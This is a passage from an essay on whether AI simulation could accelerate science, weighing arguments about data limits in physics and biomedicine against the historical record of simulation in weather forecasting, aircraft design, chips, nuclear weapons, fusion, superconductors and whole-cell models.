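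He accepts that one bit of data can be expected to eliminate at most half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by their probability. So n bits can single out one hypothesis from at most 2<sup>n</sup> equally likely ones. If a theory of physics takes 10,000 bits to write down, 10,000 perfectly informative bits would be enough to pick it out from all the others of that length, and one picture in the story contains about 400 times that many bits.

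titotal (2023), in *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?*, replied that most of those bits have no bearing on the question. titotal, a computational physicist who writes under that name, considers two apples of 100 grams, half a metre apart. The gravitational pull between them would move each one by about a nanometre in ten seconds (titotal's post gives a tenth of that, through a slip in the arithmetic). A gentle breeze pushes on an apple several billion times harder. On video, both apples simply fall at the same rate and show no sign of attracting each other. To measure that attraction in the 1790s, Henry Cavendish needed large lead balls, a very sensitive balance and an enclosure to keep out draughts.

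The frames also fit many other theories. The ground might pull on everything with a constant force, or the camera might be in an accelerating spaceship. Newton's explanation requires an object out of view that is about 10^25 times as heavy as the apple, and an observer who prefers simple theories would not start there. titotal notes that the early evidence for general relativity came from a tiny anomaly in Mercury's orbit and the bending of starlight near the Sun, neither of which is visible in a video of an apple. Extra frames soon stop helping, since the 2,001st adds almost nothing to the first 2,000. titotal illustrated the post with computer graphics made by software that contained no theory of gravity.

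Part of this dispute comes from two readings of the same sentence. titotal takes Yudkowsky to mean that the machine would think general relativity fairly likely, while Yudkowsky claimed only that the machine would be considering it. That weaker claim is quite plausible, and it is even supported by the spaceship example, because Einstein built general relativity on the observation that people in a closed room can't tell gravity from acceleration. *LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026) argues that great theories don't always come from large amounts of data, since Einstein had very few relevant observations. But he had Newton's laws, Maxwell's equations and precise evidence that all bodies fall alike, and physicists still had to check his theory with telescopes. Yudkowsky is right that thinkers can form good hypotheses from very little data, but choosing between those hypotheses takes observations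 for which their predictions differ, as titotal rightly says.

Tom Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, also argues that today's language models cannot make Einstein's kind of leap. In one early attempt to check this, Zhang reports, an independent researcher named Michael Hla trained a language model only on data from before 1900, then described to it experiments that had led physicists to quantum theory and relativity. The model mostly failed, though it once suggested that light breaks up into many independent pulses, an idea close to the photon. This is weak evidence about what a superintelligence could do, because the model was one person's project and was trained on the limited writing of the nineteenth century.

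The apple example also favours Yudkowsky because the laws of physics are short. Much of biology consists of accidents of evolution that no short law predicts, and the human genome alone takes about six billion bits to write down. A machine given the genome and the laws of physics could in principle calculate the rest. But Yudkowsky's theoretical limit assumes unlimited computing power, and simulating a cell atom by atom is far beyond any real computer. So a machine that lacked data about living things would often also lack the computing power to calculate what was missing.

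### Does biomedicine have enough data?

The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller applies the data argument to ageing in *Artificial Superintelligence is not going to magically cure all diseases*. He points out that image and language models learned from billions of actual pictures and texts, not from academic papers about them. Medicine has no equivalent collection of detailed measurements from human bodies. To build one, researchers would need consent from millions of people of different ages, ancestries and states of health. He adds that developers can judge a picture or a paragraph at a glance, while the effects of a longevity drug may take decades to appear. In the discussion below his post, he guesses that scientists have 0.01% of the data needed to cure ageing.

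One commenter replied that a superintelligence wouldn't have to wait for others' data. It could run trillions of experiments on tiny chips that hold human tissue, try to make worms immortal, and study cancer in zebrafish, which can develop tumours within two to four weeks. It could also test repairs on donated bodies, since more than 20,000 people a year leave theirs to science. The commenter suggested that it could need less data by simulating biology from the atoms up, with simpler models at larger scales. Miller called this wildly speculative, and said that biology has no first principles from which to simulate a body across so many scales of size and time. Another commenter granted that slow experiments might be unavoidable but still expected results within a decade.

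The reply about experiments is stronger than Miller allows, partly because a machine can choose which experiments to run. If one unknown gene out of 20,000 causes an effect, a scientist who could switch off any half of the candidates could follow Yudkowsky's rule of one half, halving the list each time, and find the gene in 15 experiments. Nobody can do exactly this, because a cell with half its genes switched off would die. But in 2023 Douglas Yao and colleagues tested several genetic changes at once, either in the same cell or in cells measured together, and used statistics to separate the effects. They matched the accuracy of the usual method at about a tenth of the cost.

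Miller's 0.01% is only a guess, but taken literally it means that scientists need 10,000 times as much data as they have. Markov Bio found in a 2022 essay that the number of cells per study in the Human Cell Atlas, an international project to map every type of human cell, was growing tenfold about every three years. The price of sequencing DNA, which most such studies rely on, was halving every two years. A 10,000-fold increase takes about 12 years at the atlas's growth rate, or about 27 years if budgets stay constant and data grows only as fast as sequencing gets cheaper.

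More data from cells in a dish would not answer Miller's point about whole people. UK Biobank is the closest thing to the collection he wants. It recruited half a million volunteers between 2006 and 2010, and has since sequenced nearly all their genomes and scanned about 100,000 of them. It shows that large numbers of people will consent, but its data are observational, and it still takes years to see how the volunteers age. Experiments on zebrafish and chips give fast feedback, but not about whole people, so Miller's argument about slow feedback holds even if his argument about the quantity of data does not.

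### Instruments that kill the cell

Alex Plesa has spent ten years building predictive models of how human cells age, and thinks that biologists are collecting the wrong kind of data. *AI for Bio Doesn't Need More Data* (Plesa, 2026) starts with a white blood cell chasing bacteria, constantly correcting its course. The most detailed way to study the cell is to break it open and read which of its 20,000 genes are active, but this kills it, so the biologist gets only one snapshot. Biologists can also make a few proteins glow and watch them in the living cell, but beyond three or four the colours start to blend. According to Plesa, an instrument can be fast, broad or harmless to the cell, but only two of the three at once.

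Biologists can measure a fresh batch of cells every hour, killing each batch in the process, and string the snapshots together, but the combined record may not match the history of any single cell. Suppose each cell switches a gene on abruptly, but different cells do so at different times. The gene's average activity would rise smoothly from batch to batch. A simulator trained on the averages would learn a gradual process, and data from a billion more cells would only make the smooth curve more precise. Single-cell snapshots would show that the switch is abrupt, but not which cells in an earlier batch would have switched next.

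Plesa's example of what biology could be is the work of Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley, who explained in 1952 how nerve cells produce electrical signals. They used a voltage clamp, a device that measures the voltage across a cell's membrane and continuously feeds in enough current to hold that voltage at a chosen level. The current shows how the membrane's channels open and close. Because they could read and control the voltage faster than the cell could change it, they got equations that still predict nerve impulses. Plesa acknowledges that they controlled one variable out of thousands.

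Plesa writes that biologists have to break a cell open to read its active genes, but in 2022 Wanze Chen and colleagues drew a tiny sample out of living cells, read the active genes from it, and kept most of the cells alive. They did this for hundreds of cells, whereas methods that kill cells handle millions. Snapshots are also good enough for some purposes. CellGemma was trained on them and helped find compounds that worked on real cancer cells. Plesa's objection matters most for ageing and other slow processes, where researchers want to know the order of events within one cell or one person.

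### The Virtual Biology Initiative

In April, Biohub (2026), a non-profit research organisation funded by Mark Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan, launched the largest coordinated attempt to supply the missing data, with $500 million over five years. It says that an accurate model of the cell will require orders of magnitude more data than exist today, and cites the Protein Data Bank as a precedent. It already supports the Billion Cells Project, a set of 17 projects that study how cells behave and what their genes do. In October, the US Department of Energy, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and three companies joined the effort, bringing the total to $1.8 billion (Biohub, *Open data for predictive AI models of biology*, 2026).

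| Contributor | Amount | What it pays for |
|---|---|---|
| Biohub | $500 million | $400 million for new technology and Biohub's own data, $100 million for research elsewhere |
| Department of Energy | Over $500 million in five years | Laboratory measurement, modelling and computing |
| NIH | Over $500 million, from past budgets | Existing datasets and repositories |
| Google DeepMind, Isomorphic Labs and Meta | $300 million | New technology and datasets |

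The October announcement added only about $800 million of the $1.8 billion, because the government had already spent the NIH's share and Biohub had pledged its own in April. Even the full $1.8 billion is about an eighth of the cost of replacing the structures behind AlphaFold, although measuring one cell costs much less than determining one protein structure. The data will eventually be open to everyone, but Constantin (2026), in *Meta, Google DeepMind and the US back Biohub’s $1.8bn AI biology push*, reports that the companies get a year of exclusive access first.

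The plans do address the problems of intervention and instruments. The partners want to record how cells respond to interventions, across far more cell types and conditions than anyone has studied. NIH (2026) acknowledges that this will take technologies for studying cells "at scales and speeds that current instruments cannot capture", which is close to Plesa's complaint. Biohub's $400 million covers microscopes that can follow millions to billions of cells in living tissue, and cryo-electron tomography, which shows nearly atomic detail but only in frozen cells.

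Nobody knows whether this will be enough. In Axios' *Zuckerberg-backed Biohub bets $500M on AI biology* (2026), Biohub's head of science, Alex Rives, says that most current datasets cover about a billion cells and that he hopes for at least ten times as many. He adds that researchers don't yet know the slope of the scaling law for cells, the rule that relates a model's accuracy to the amount of data. In other fields the error often follows a formula like

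E(N) = E<sub>∞</sub> + A·N<sup>−α</sup>,

where N is the number of examples and α is the slope. If α is 0.5, ten times as many cells would remove about two-thirds of the error that data can remove. If α is 0.1, they would remove about a fifth, and halving that error would take a thousand times as many cells. E<sub>∞</sub> is the error that remains however many cells of the same kind researchers measure, and reducing it takes new interventions and better instruments.

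## The record in weather, engineering and physics

Nobody knows yet how much a cell simulator would improve with more data. But weather forecasters, aircraft designers, chip makers and weapons physicists have relied on simulation for decades, long enough to measure how much it has helped them.

### Weather: one day per decade

Before computers, forecasters drew maps of air pressure and used experience to guess where storms would go. Britain's Meteorological Office also kept an index of old weather maps, so that a forecaster could find a past day with similar weather and look up what had followed. Lewis Fry Richardson, who joined the office in 1913, doubted that the weather repeats itself closely enough for this to work. He decided to calculate the weather from the laws of physics.

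Richardson used the equations for moving air to calculate how pressure and wind would change over six hours at two points in central Europe. According to *The man who forecasted weather with a pencil* (2026), the arithmetic took him about six weeks. He predicted that the pressure would rise by 145 hectopascals, more than the difference between ordinary air and the centre of a severe hurricane, but the actual pressure hardly changed. In *The origins of computer weather prediction and climate modeling*, Lynch (2007) describes repeating the calculation on a computer and getting the same absurd answer. After he adjusted the starting data to remove a mismatch between the pressures and the winds, the method gave a change of less than one hectopascal. Richardson's simulator was therefore sound, and the error came from his starting data.

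Richardson hoped that people would one day be able "to advance the computations faster than the weather advances". In 1950 a team led by Jule Charney made four forecasts on ENIAC, an early electronic computer, using much simpler equations. Each 24-hour forecast took about 24 hours, so the team only just kept pace with the weather. Computers could not handle the full equations until the 1970s, half a century after Richardson published his book.

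Forecasts have improved steadily since then. *The quiet revolution of numerical weather prediction* (Bauer, Thorpe and Brunet, 2015) found that forecasts for three to ten days ahead had improved by about one day per decade, so that a six-day forecast was as good as a five-day forecast ten years earlier. Computing power grew tenfold every five years over the same period, so each extra day of useful forecast came with about a hundred times as much computing.

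Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, found a similar pattern in temperature forecasts from the US weather agency, NOAA. The average error three days ahead fell from 5.8°F in 1972 to 3.0°F in 2017. Each tenfold increase in computing power was associated with a drop in error of about a third of a degree. If that relationship continued, halving the remaining error would take roughly 30,000 times as much computing power. Satellites and mathematical methods also improved in those years, so the statistics can't show how much of the gain came from computers. For evidence that computing power helps, Thompson and colleagues rely on the agency's experiments, which show that giving a forecast more computing time improves it.

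Better weather forecasts need much more computation, partly because halving the width of the boxes into which a model divides the atmosphere takes about eight times as much. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) narrowed its boxes from 210 kilometres in 1979 to 9 kilometres in 2016, which at that rate takes about 13,000 times as much computation. Chaos accounts for much of the rest of the increase, because how far ahead a forecast is useful grows only with the logarithm of the precision of its starting data.

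Forecasters also needed far more measurements. By 2015 a global forecast used about ten million observations a day, most of which were not available in Richardson's time. Satellites made forecasts for the southern hemisphere, which has few weather stations, almost as accurate as those for the north. Bauer and colleagues traced much of the error in a bad six-day forecast for Europe in February 2014 to a patch of the tropical Pacific with hardly any wind measurements. When they reran the forecast and kept that patch close to what had really happened, the error over Europe fell by about half.

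Two advantages made this improvement possible. Forecasters learn within days whether they were right, everywhere on Earth, and they can rerun old forecasts to test a change to the model. They are also always simulating the same atmosphere, although they adjust many formulas, such as those for clouds too small for the model's boxes, to fit measurements.

### Learned weather models

A century later, AI researchers have revived the approach that Richardson rejected, predicting the weather from records of past weather. Lang and Magnusson (2025), in *AIFS ENS becomes operational*, explain that a learned weather model is trained to step from one recorded state of the atmosphere to the next. To make a forecast, it predicts the state a few hours ahead, then repeats the process starting from its own prediction.

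Jason Lee (2026), in *AI 기상예측 모델, 슈퍼컴퓨터 예보를 넘어섰나*, compares the main systems. Google DeepMind's GraphCast (2023) produces a ten-day forecast in under a minute on one chip, and beat ECMWF's best physics model on more than 90% of 1,380 measures. GenCast (2024) produces a range of possible forecasts for the next 15 days in eight minutes, and beat ECMWF's equivalent on 97.2% of 1,320 measures. Google DeepMind ran both comparisons, but the weather agencies have since reached similar conclusions. In December 2025, NOAA began using a learned global model that needs 0.3% of the computing resources of its physics model.

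ECMWF has run a learned model alongside its physics model since February 2025. In July it added an ensemble version, which makes 51 slightly different forecasts to show the range of possible weather. ECMWF (2025) reports that the ensemble is up to 20% more accurate than the physics model on many measures, runs over ten times faster and uses about a thousandth of the energy. The ensemble is less detailed, with grid boxes 31 kilometres wide instead of 9, and according to ECMWF's newsletter it does worse than the physics model high in the atmosphere.

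These models learned from a physics simulator. GraphCast trained on 39 years of ERA5, a record that ECMWF made by running its physics model over past decades and correcting it with each day's observations. The physics model fills gaps in the observations with values that fit nearby measurements. *Blending machine learning and physics-based approaches for weather and climate* (2026) therefore describes most learned models as an indirect blend of data science and physics. ECMWF's learned ensemble also gets the starting state for each forecast from a physics-based system.

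A weather model that learns from a reconstruction of the weather inherits the reconstruction's mistakes. Google tried to reduce this problem in the model it announced in *Introducing WeatherNext 3, our most advanced and accurate global weather AI model* (2026). According to its technical summary, *WeatherNext 3*, the model also uses recent satellite images and learns from the readings of individual weather stations. It predicted temperature and humidity much better than other global models at stations that were not in its training data. Its developers have started to replace the physics model's reconstruction with direct measurements, but they began from a foundation that physics models had provided.

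The gain is clearest for hurricanes. Google DeepMind's *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026) reports up to an extra day of warning, about what ten years of ordinary progress used to bring. Brian Tang's group at the University at Albany independently tested the model on 385 tropical cyclones from 2022 to 2026. According to 商傳媒's *實測 Google 颶風 AI 模型 美大學研究證實預測力超越官方* (2026), the model beat NOAA's hurricane models at every range from one to five days, and beyond one day it was about as accurate as the human forecasters. But it tended to underestimate how strong the worst storms would become. Lowry's *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (2026) reports that it was predicting storm tracks better than the official forecasts in the 2026 season.

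Simulating a new drug means predicting something unlike the training examples, so it matters a great deal whether learned weather models can predict weather more extreme than any in their training data. A study published in *Science Advances* in May 2026 found that ECMWF's physics model consistently beat GraphCast and two other learned models at forecasting record-breaking heat, cold and wind. *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (2026), a review from November, also concludes that physics models are still the best at predicting events outside the training data. But it notes that almost all such tests used learned models that give a single forecast and were trained to minimise squared error.

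That kind of training would produce this weakness even in a model that had learned the correct probabilities of extremes. Suppose the record is 42°C and tomorrow's high is equally likely to be 38°C or 44°C. The forecast with the smallest expected squared error is 41°C, so the model will not predict a record despite the 50% chance of one. *Beyond the record* (2026) argues that it is fairer to test whether a model assigns a reasonable probability to the record. It tested learned models that produce a range of forecasts, and its results challenge the claim that AI generally fails beyond historical extremes. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (2026) goes further for heat, as its title indicates. So at least part of the failure on records came from how developers trained the early models. Even so, a record heatwave is a stronger version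 of something that appears thousands of times in the models' training data, while a drug with a new mechanism may not be a variation on anything a model was trained on.

### Aircraft: fewer wings in the tunnel

Until the 1970s, aircraft designers found the best shape for a wing mainly by building models and testing them in wind tunnels. Computational fluid dynamics (CFD), which calculates how air flows over a shape, then replaced many of those tests. The number of wings Boeing tested for each new airliner fell from 77 around 1980 to 11 in the 2000s (Boeing, 2008). For the 787, then called the 7E7, Boeing expected to test fewer than a dozen, compared with as many as 60 for some earlier aircraft, but it still planned more than 15,000 hours in wind tunnels (Boeing, 2004). According to a 2009 Boeing presentation, wind-tunnel testing at this stage of design fell by 50%, much less than the number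 of wings did, though the two figures may not cover the same years.

The difficulty is turbulence. Air moving past a wing breaks into eddies, ranging from as large as the wing to smaller than a millimetre, and calculating all of them takes far too much computation. In 2000 Philippe Spalart, a turbulence specialist at Boeing, estimated that computers would be able to do this for a whole airliner in about 2080. Engineers instead calculate the average flow and estimate the effect of the eddies with a formula whose constants are fitted to laboratory measurements of simple flows.

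This works well in normal cruising flight, when air follows the surface of the wing, but badly when the flow separates, or breaks away from the surface, as it does close to a stall and in violent manoeuvres. Boeing (2009) shows calculations that differed from wind-tunnel measurements for a four-engine aircraft in a steep, high-speed dive, and calls the problem typical of "the edge of the envelope", the limits of speed and load within which an aircraft can fly. It also lists the flow over extended flaps during take-off and landing as an unsolved challenge. Newer methods that calculate the larger eddies directly have predicted maximum lift more accurately, but they need far more computation. So CFD was least reliable in the conditions that matter most for safety. *On the role and challenges of CFD in the aerospace industry* (Spalart and Venkatakrishnan, 2016) nonetheless describes its role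 as increasingly crucial, including in certification.

Better simulation didn't shorten the development of whole aircraft. Boeing took about four years to get the 767 from launch to its first passengers in 1982, nearly five years for the 777 in 1995, and seven and a half for the 787 in 2011. The 787 was a more ambitious aircraft, with a largely carbon-fibre body and a new network of suppliers, who caused many of the delays. In 2009 Boeing also postponed the first flight after a test on a full-size airframe found more strain where the wings join the body than its computer models had predicted. CFD probably saved time on the wings, and it certainly gave Boeing better wings for the money, but other work determined how long the whole aircraft took.

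### Chips: an accurate simulator is not enough

Chip designers have much better simulators than biologists do. A digital chip consists of switches that its designers arranged themselves, each meant to be either on or off. The designers write a complete description of the logic, and a computer can calculate every signal at every tick of the clock, with no unknown constants to calibrate. Designers used to build prototypes from separate components, but this became unworkable once chips had many thousands of switches, and simulation replaced it.

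Yet most new chips do not work properly the first time a factory makes them. Siemens EDA, which sells chip-design software, and the Wilson Research Group regularly survey engineers on whether their last project could go into production without a second manufacturing attempt.

| Survey | Projects that succeeded at first manufacture | How the survey found engineers |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 to 2020 | 30–33%, except 26% in 2018 | Industry lists |
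| 2022 | 24% | Industry lists |
| 2024 | 14% | A company that supplies survey participants |
| 2026 | 5% | A company that supplies survey participants |

The figures up to 2020 come from Verification Academy's *Redefining Static and Formal Verification*, the 2022 figure from Semiconductor Engineering's *First-Time Silicon Success Plummets*, and the latest from Siemens EDA's *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026). Siemens EDA's *Functional Verification Study Survey Methodology Evolution* warns against comparing exact values from before and after a change in how participants were found. The 2026 survey also had many participants who work on processors and AI accelerators, which are among the hardest chips to get right. Its summary counts only 320 people whose projects involve manufacturing a new chip of any kind, so 5% is about 16 of them. Even in the best years before the change,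 the failure rate was about two in three.

One reason is that even an accurate simulator can't cover everything a chip might do. A chip with just 300 bits of memory can be in 2<sup>300</sup> states, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, and real chips have billions of bits. Simulation is also slow. A simulator that manages a thousand clock ticks a second needs about 35 days to simulate one second of a three-gigahertz chip's operation. Engineers therefore have to choose which situations to simulate, and they miss some. Semiconductor Engineering's *Trouble Ahead For IC Verification* gives a rule of thumb that the difficulty of checking a design grows as the square of its complexity. Formal verification can prove mathematically that a design has a certain property without trying every case, but engineers still have to think of the right property.

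Simulation also can't show engineers whether a chip's specification is right. A common cause of a second attempt is a specification that changed or was misunderstood. The 2026 survey found faults in logic, firmware, power, timing and security. Siemens EDA's *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) describes how a finished product can fail even when every block of the chip passes its checks, because of how the blocks, the software and the power supply affect one another under real conditions. A cell, which nobody designed in blocks, has even more interactions of this kind.

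Chip makers used much of the improvement in their tools to attempt far more complex designs, so the falling success rate doesn't mean that the simulators got worse. Some large companies now plan for as many as four further attempts after the first manufacture. A modern processor would be impossible to design without simulation, but checking a design still takes about half of a project's time.

### Nuclear weapons: a simulator nobody can fully test

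The United States carried out 1,054 nuclear tests between 1945 and September 1992, then stopped. Since then, weapons scientists have had to judge without test explosions whether ageing warheads would still work. Simulation replaced the tests, but it took years to develop. In the mid-1990s, the Department of Energy estimated that simulating a whole weapon in three dimensions would require a computer capable of 100 trillion operations a second, and it got one in 2005.

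The simulations depend heavily on data from the old nuclear tests. Designers had long adjusted factors in their programs until the output matched test results. After 1992 they replaced some of these factors with better physics and checked the new programs against the same results. They also continued experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion, including detonating ordinary explosives around small amounts of plutonium in tunnels in Nevada.

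The weapons laboratories used experiments as well as calculation to find out how plutonium ages. Plutonium's radioactivity slowly damages the metal, so scientists mixed in a more radioactive form that caused the same damage sixteen times faster, then measured the samples. In 2006 an independent panel reviewed the laboratories' studies and concluded that the plutonium cores of most weapon types should last at least 100 years. Biologists have no comparably reliable way to speed up aging in people.

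In one sense this is the most complete replacement of experiments by simulation in any field, since full-scale tests went from several a year to none. But the simulations were meant to maintain designs that had already worked. The US government promised that even the W93, a new warhead it plans for submarines, would be based on designs from the testing era. Because the tests stopped, the laboratories can check the parts, but nobody can measure how accurate the simulations are for a complete weapon.

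### Fusion: the forecast that failed and the one that succeeded

One source of such checks is the National Ignition Facility (NIF) at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California. *Machine Learning Enabled Quantitative Prediction of the First-Ever Igniting Inertial Confinement Fusion* (Kustowski, Gaffney and colleagues, 2023) lists nuclear stockpile work, clean energy and basic science among its uses. NIF fires 192 lasers into a small metal cylinder, filling it with X-rays. The X-rays crush a capsule of hydrogen fuel until its nuclei fuse. NIF defines ignition as getting more energy from fusion than the lasers delivered.

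The laboratory's simulations, built on decades of weapons and laser research, indicated that the facility would achieve this. A campaign to do so ended unsuccessfully in September 2012. The best shots had produced a few thousand joules of fusion energy from well over a million joules of laser light, and the fuel had reached only about half the pressure it needed. Real implosions were more lopsided than the simulated ones, and material from the capsule mixed with the fuel and cooled it. The physicists understood most of the relevant laws, but their predictions were wrong because of small imperfections and the approximations needed to make the calculation possible.

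Over the next ten years they changed the laser pulse, the capsule and the cylinder, and learned from each shot. They also changed how they made predictions, using a method described in *Data-driven Prediction of Scaling and Ignition of Inertial Confinement Fusion Experiments*. The team ran many simulations with different assumptions about the flaws in a shot, and trained a neural network to imitate the results quickly. It then used data from earlier shots to work out which assumptions were plausible, applied those to the new design, and counted how often the result was ignition.

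On 5 December 2022 a shot at the National Ignition Facility released 3.15 million joules of fusion energy from about 2.1 million joules of laser light. A week earlier, the team had calculated the probability of ignition. Imperial College London's *Predicting fusion ignition*, an announcement of a talk, puts that probability at around 50%. The published paper, *Predicting fusion ignition at the National Ignition Facility with physics-informed deep learning* (Spears, Brandon and colleagues, 2025), gives it as more than 70%. One success is too little evidence to tell which figure was better, since it favours a forecast of 70% over one of 50% by only 1.4 to 1. More impressively, the method had given much lower odds to earlier designs, which did not ignite.

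Physicists at the University of Rochester, who use a smaller laser called Omega, also found that simulations alone disagreed with their experiments. They used statistical models to relate the simulations' predictions to the results of past experiments, and in 2019 they reported that designs chosen this way had tripled the fusion yield. In both laboratories, simulations that had failed to replace experiments became useful once researchers corrected them with experimental results.

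### Superconductors that theorists found first

A superconductor carries electric current without resistance, usually only when it is very cold. For most of the twentieth century, experimenters found new superconductors by trial and error. Hydrogen-rich superconductors are the clearest case of researchers instead using a computer to propose a material that nobody had yet made.

Theorists first choose some elements and a pressure. A program generates thousands of possible crystal structures and uses density functional theory to find those with the lowest energy, which are the most likely to form. The theorists then calculate how the atoms vibrate and how strongly the vibrations bind electrons into pairs, which determines the temperature below which the material superconducts. Hydrogen suits this method because its atoms are light and vibrate fast, and because physicists have understood this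 kind of superconductivity since the 1950s.

*Isotropic Superconductivity in Room-temperature Superconductor LaSc2H24* (2026) recounts the main steps toward a room-temperature superconductor. In 2012 theorists predicted that calcium and hydrogen would form a superconductor, CaH<sub>6</sub>, under pressure, and two teams made it about ten years later. In 2017 theorists predicted the lanthanum hydride LaH<sub>10</sub>, and within two years experimenters confirmed that it superconducts at up to 260 kelvin (−13°C). In 2024 He, Zhao and colleagues calculated in *Predicted hot superconductivity in LaSc2H24 under pressure* that a hydride of lanthanum and scandium would superconduct at up to 316 kelvin (43°C). Physics World's *Ternary hydride shows signs of room-temperature superconductivity at high pressures* reports that a Chinese team then made a lanthanum–scandium hydride that superconducts at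 up to 298 kelvin (25°C).

Theory sped up the discovery of these superconductors by giving experimenters specific compounds to try. Before 2015 the highest confirmed temperature for any superconductor was about 164 kelvin. Experimenters would have been very unlikely to find the new compounds by chance, because each attempt means squeezing a speck of material between two diamonds. But the predictions were not always right. YH<sub>6</sub>, made of yttrium and hydrogen, superconducts at a much lower temperature than the 251 to 264 kelvin that theorists had calculated. When another group put lanthanum, scandium and hydrogen under somewhat lower pressure, it got mainly a different compound, which superconducts at up to 248 kelvin.

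No one can use these materials yet. The room-temperature superconductor needs about 2.5 million times atmospheric pressure, roughly the pressure in the Earth's outer core. Theorists used simulation to look for superconductors that work at high temperatures, whatever the pressure, and they succeeded. Simulation contributed little to the discovery of the cuprates, a family of copper-based superconductors that work at ordinary pressure. Two experimenters discovered the first of them in 1986, to the surprise of most theorists, and the standard method for calculating the temperature below which a material superconducts does not work on them.

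### The common pattern, and the cases left out

In these fields, simulators depended more on measurements of the real system as they improved, but the fields differed in how quickly those measurements arrived. Weather forecasters can check their predictions every day, and their forecasts have improved steadily for over forty years. NIF's physicists could fire only a limited number of full-scale shots each year, and went from a failed forecast to a successful one in a decade. Weapons scientists cannot check a complete prediction, so they stay close to old designs. A simulator of human ageing would be more like a weapons simulator than a weather simulator, because checking its main prediction would take decades.

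Progress did not become explosive in any of these fields. Forecasters needed exponentially more computing for steady gains, and learned models then gave them a large jump in speed and a smaller one in accuracy. It is too early to say whether more such jumps will follow. Chips come closest to the feedback that an explosion requires, because faster chips run the simulators that engineers use to design the next ones. This helped keep the number of transistors on a chip doubling about every two years for roughly half a century. That is extraordinarily fast, but the doubling time did not keep getting shorter, which a singularity would require.

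These cases are a seriously biased sample, because they are famous for simulation becoming useful in them. Earthquakes are a less encouraging case. Geophysicists know the basic mechanics of how a fault slips and have simulated it for decades, but nobody has reliably predicted the time and place of a major earthquake, partly because no one can measure the stresses deep in the rock. The same bias occurs within fields. People remember LaH<sub>10</sub> but pay much less attention to the many predicted hydrides that nobody has made or that turned out worse than expected. A fair estimate of how often simulation speeds up a science would require a list of the fields where people have tried it, and no such list exists.

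These cases could also make simulation look less powerful than it will be in biology. Even a mediocre simulator could save drug developers years by replacing some of their many slow experiments, whereas forecasters had none to replace, since nobody can run the same week of weather twice. Most of this record also predates learned simulators, which have been competitive in weather only since about 2022. On the other hand, forecasters, aircraft designers and fusion physicists all started with equations they trusted, and biologists have no such equations for a whole cell.

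## Simulating cells, organisms and brains

Biologists can simulate a cell in two ways, neither of which needs a single set of equations for the whole cell. One is to list every known reaction, measure or estimate how fast each one runs, and have a computer run them all together. The result is called a whole-cell model, and it is meant to cover everything a cell does. The other is to train an AI model, called an AI virtual cell, on measurements of cells with and without some intervention. Whole-cell models have progressed furthest with tiny bacteria. AI virtual cells simulate human cells, but most predict only how active each gene is.

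### Building a cell from its reactions

Jonathan Karr, Markus Covert and colleagues published the first whole-cell model in 2012. They chose *Mycoplasma genitalium*, a bacterium with only 525 genes, and divided its life into 28 processes, such as copying DNA and making proteins. Each process had its own program, using the mathematics that suited it. For every simulated second, each program read the current molecule counts, calculated what its process would do, and updated the counts for the other programs. The team collected more than 1,900 parameters from over 900 publications, many of them about other bacteria. Simulating one division took about ten hours, roughly as long as the real bacterium takes.

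Karr's team then disabled the genes one at a time in the simulation and predicted with 79% accuracy which ones the bacterium cannot live without. About four-fifths of the genes in such a small genome are essential, so calling every gene essential would have been about as accurate. The model did beat chance at identifying the dispensable genes, and its errors were useful. In 2013 the group compared simulated growth with the growth of real mutants, used the mismatches to infer how fast certain enzymes work, and confirmed the new values in the laboratory.

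*Bringing the genetically minimal cell to life on a computer in 4D* (Thornburg, Maytin and colleagues, March 2026) presents the most detailed whole-cell model so far. The model simulates the full life cycle of JCVI-syn3A, or Syn3A, a bacterium that other researchers had stripped of almost every gene it could do without. The bacterium has 493 genes and divides about every 100 minutes. Karr's team mostly tracked the number of each kind of molecule, while the Syn3A team also tracked their positions. Position matters because a small cell contains only a few copies of many molecules, and two molecules have to meet before they can react.

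No single method can simulate everything in the cell. Plenty of Room's newsletter article *Have you ever wanted to simulate a whole cell* describes the four methods that the team combined.

| Method | How it works | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Reaction and diffusion on a grid | Molecules hop at random between small boxes and may react when they share one | Making proteins, breaking down RNA |
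| Random reactions without positions | The computer draws at random when each reaction happens | Copying genes into RNA, supplying amino acids to the protein-making machinery |
| Differential equations | Concentrations change smoothly | Breaking down sugar, making lipids and the building blocks of DNA |
| Brownian dynamics | Random kicks push a chain of beads around | The chromosome |

In the two random methods, if n molecules can each react at a rate k, the chance of a reaction in a short time Δt is about knΔt. The four methods affect one another. The supply of DNA building blocks from metabolism sets how fast the chromosome copies itself. New lipids and proteins enter the membrane and make the cell grow. The chromosome's changing position affects which genes the cell can copy into RNA.

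Randomness makes every run different, so the team simulated 50 cells. Each took four to six days and about 250 hours of graphics-processor time, so the simulation runs roughly 50 to 80 times slower than the real bacterium. Adding space made the simulation more realistic but much slower than the 2012 model, which ran about as fast as its bacterium.

In Thornburg and colleagues' simulation, the membrane took about 105 minutes to double, which matched the experiments. Their earlier model, which did not represent space, had predicted 97 minutes. The new simulation also reproduced how long RNA molecules last, how many ribosomes (the machines that make proteins) a cell has, and how far DNA copying has progressed in a growing population.

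Some of this agreement comes from calibration, adjusting a model until its output matches measurements. Images of real cells constrained how the simulated cell grew, and ScienceBlog reports that collaborators produced new images and DNA sequences to test and refine the model. The team also added a small force to pull the two copies of the chromosome apart, because the simulated cells would not divide without it. Biologists are still working out how much each of several mechanisms contributes to that separation, according to *Chromosome segregation in a minimal bacterial cell driven by SMC protein complexes*. Some of the model's data came from other bacteria. The model also doesn't let several ribosomes work on one RNA molecule at once, as they can in real cells, so it makes too little protein.

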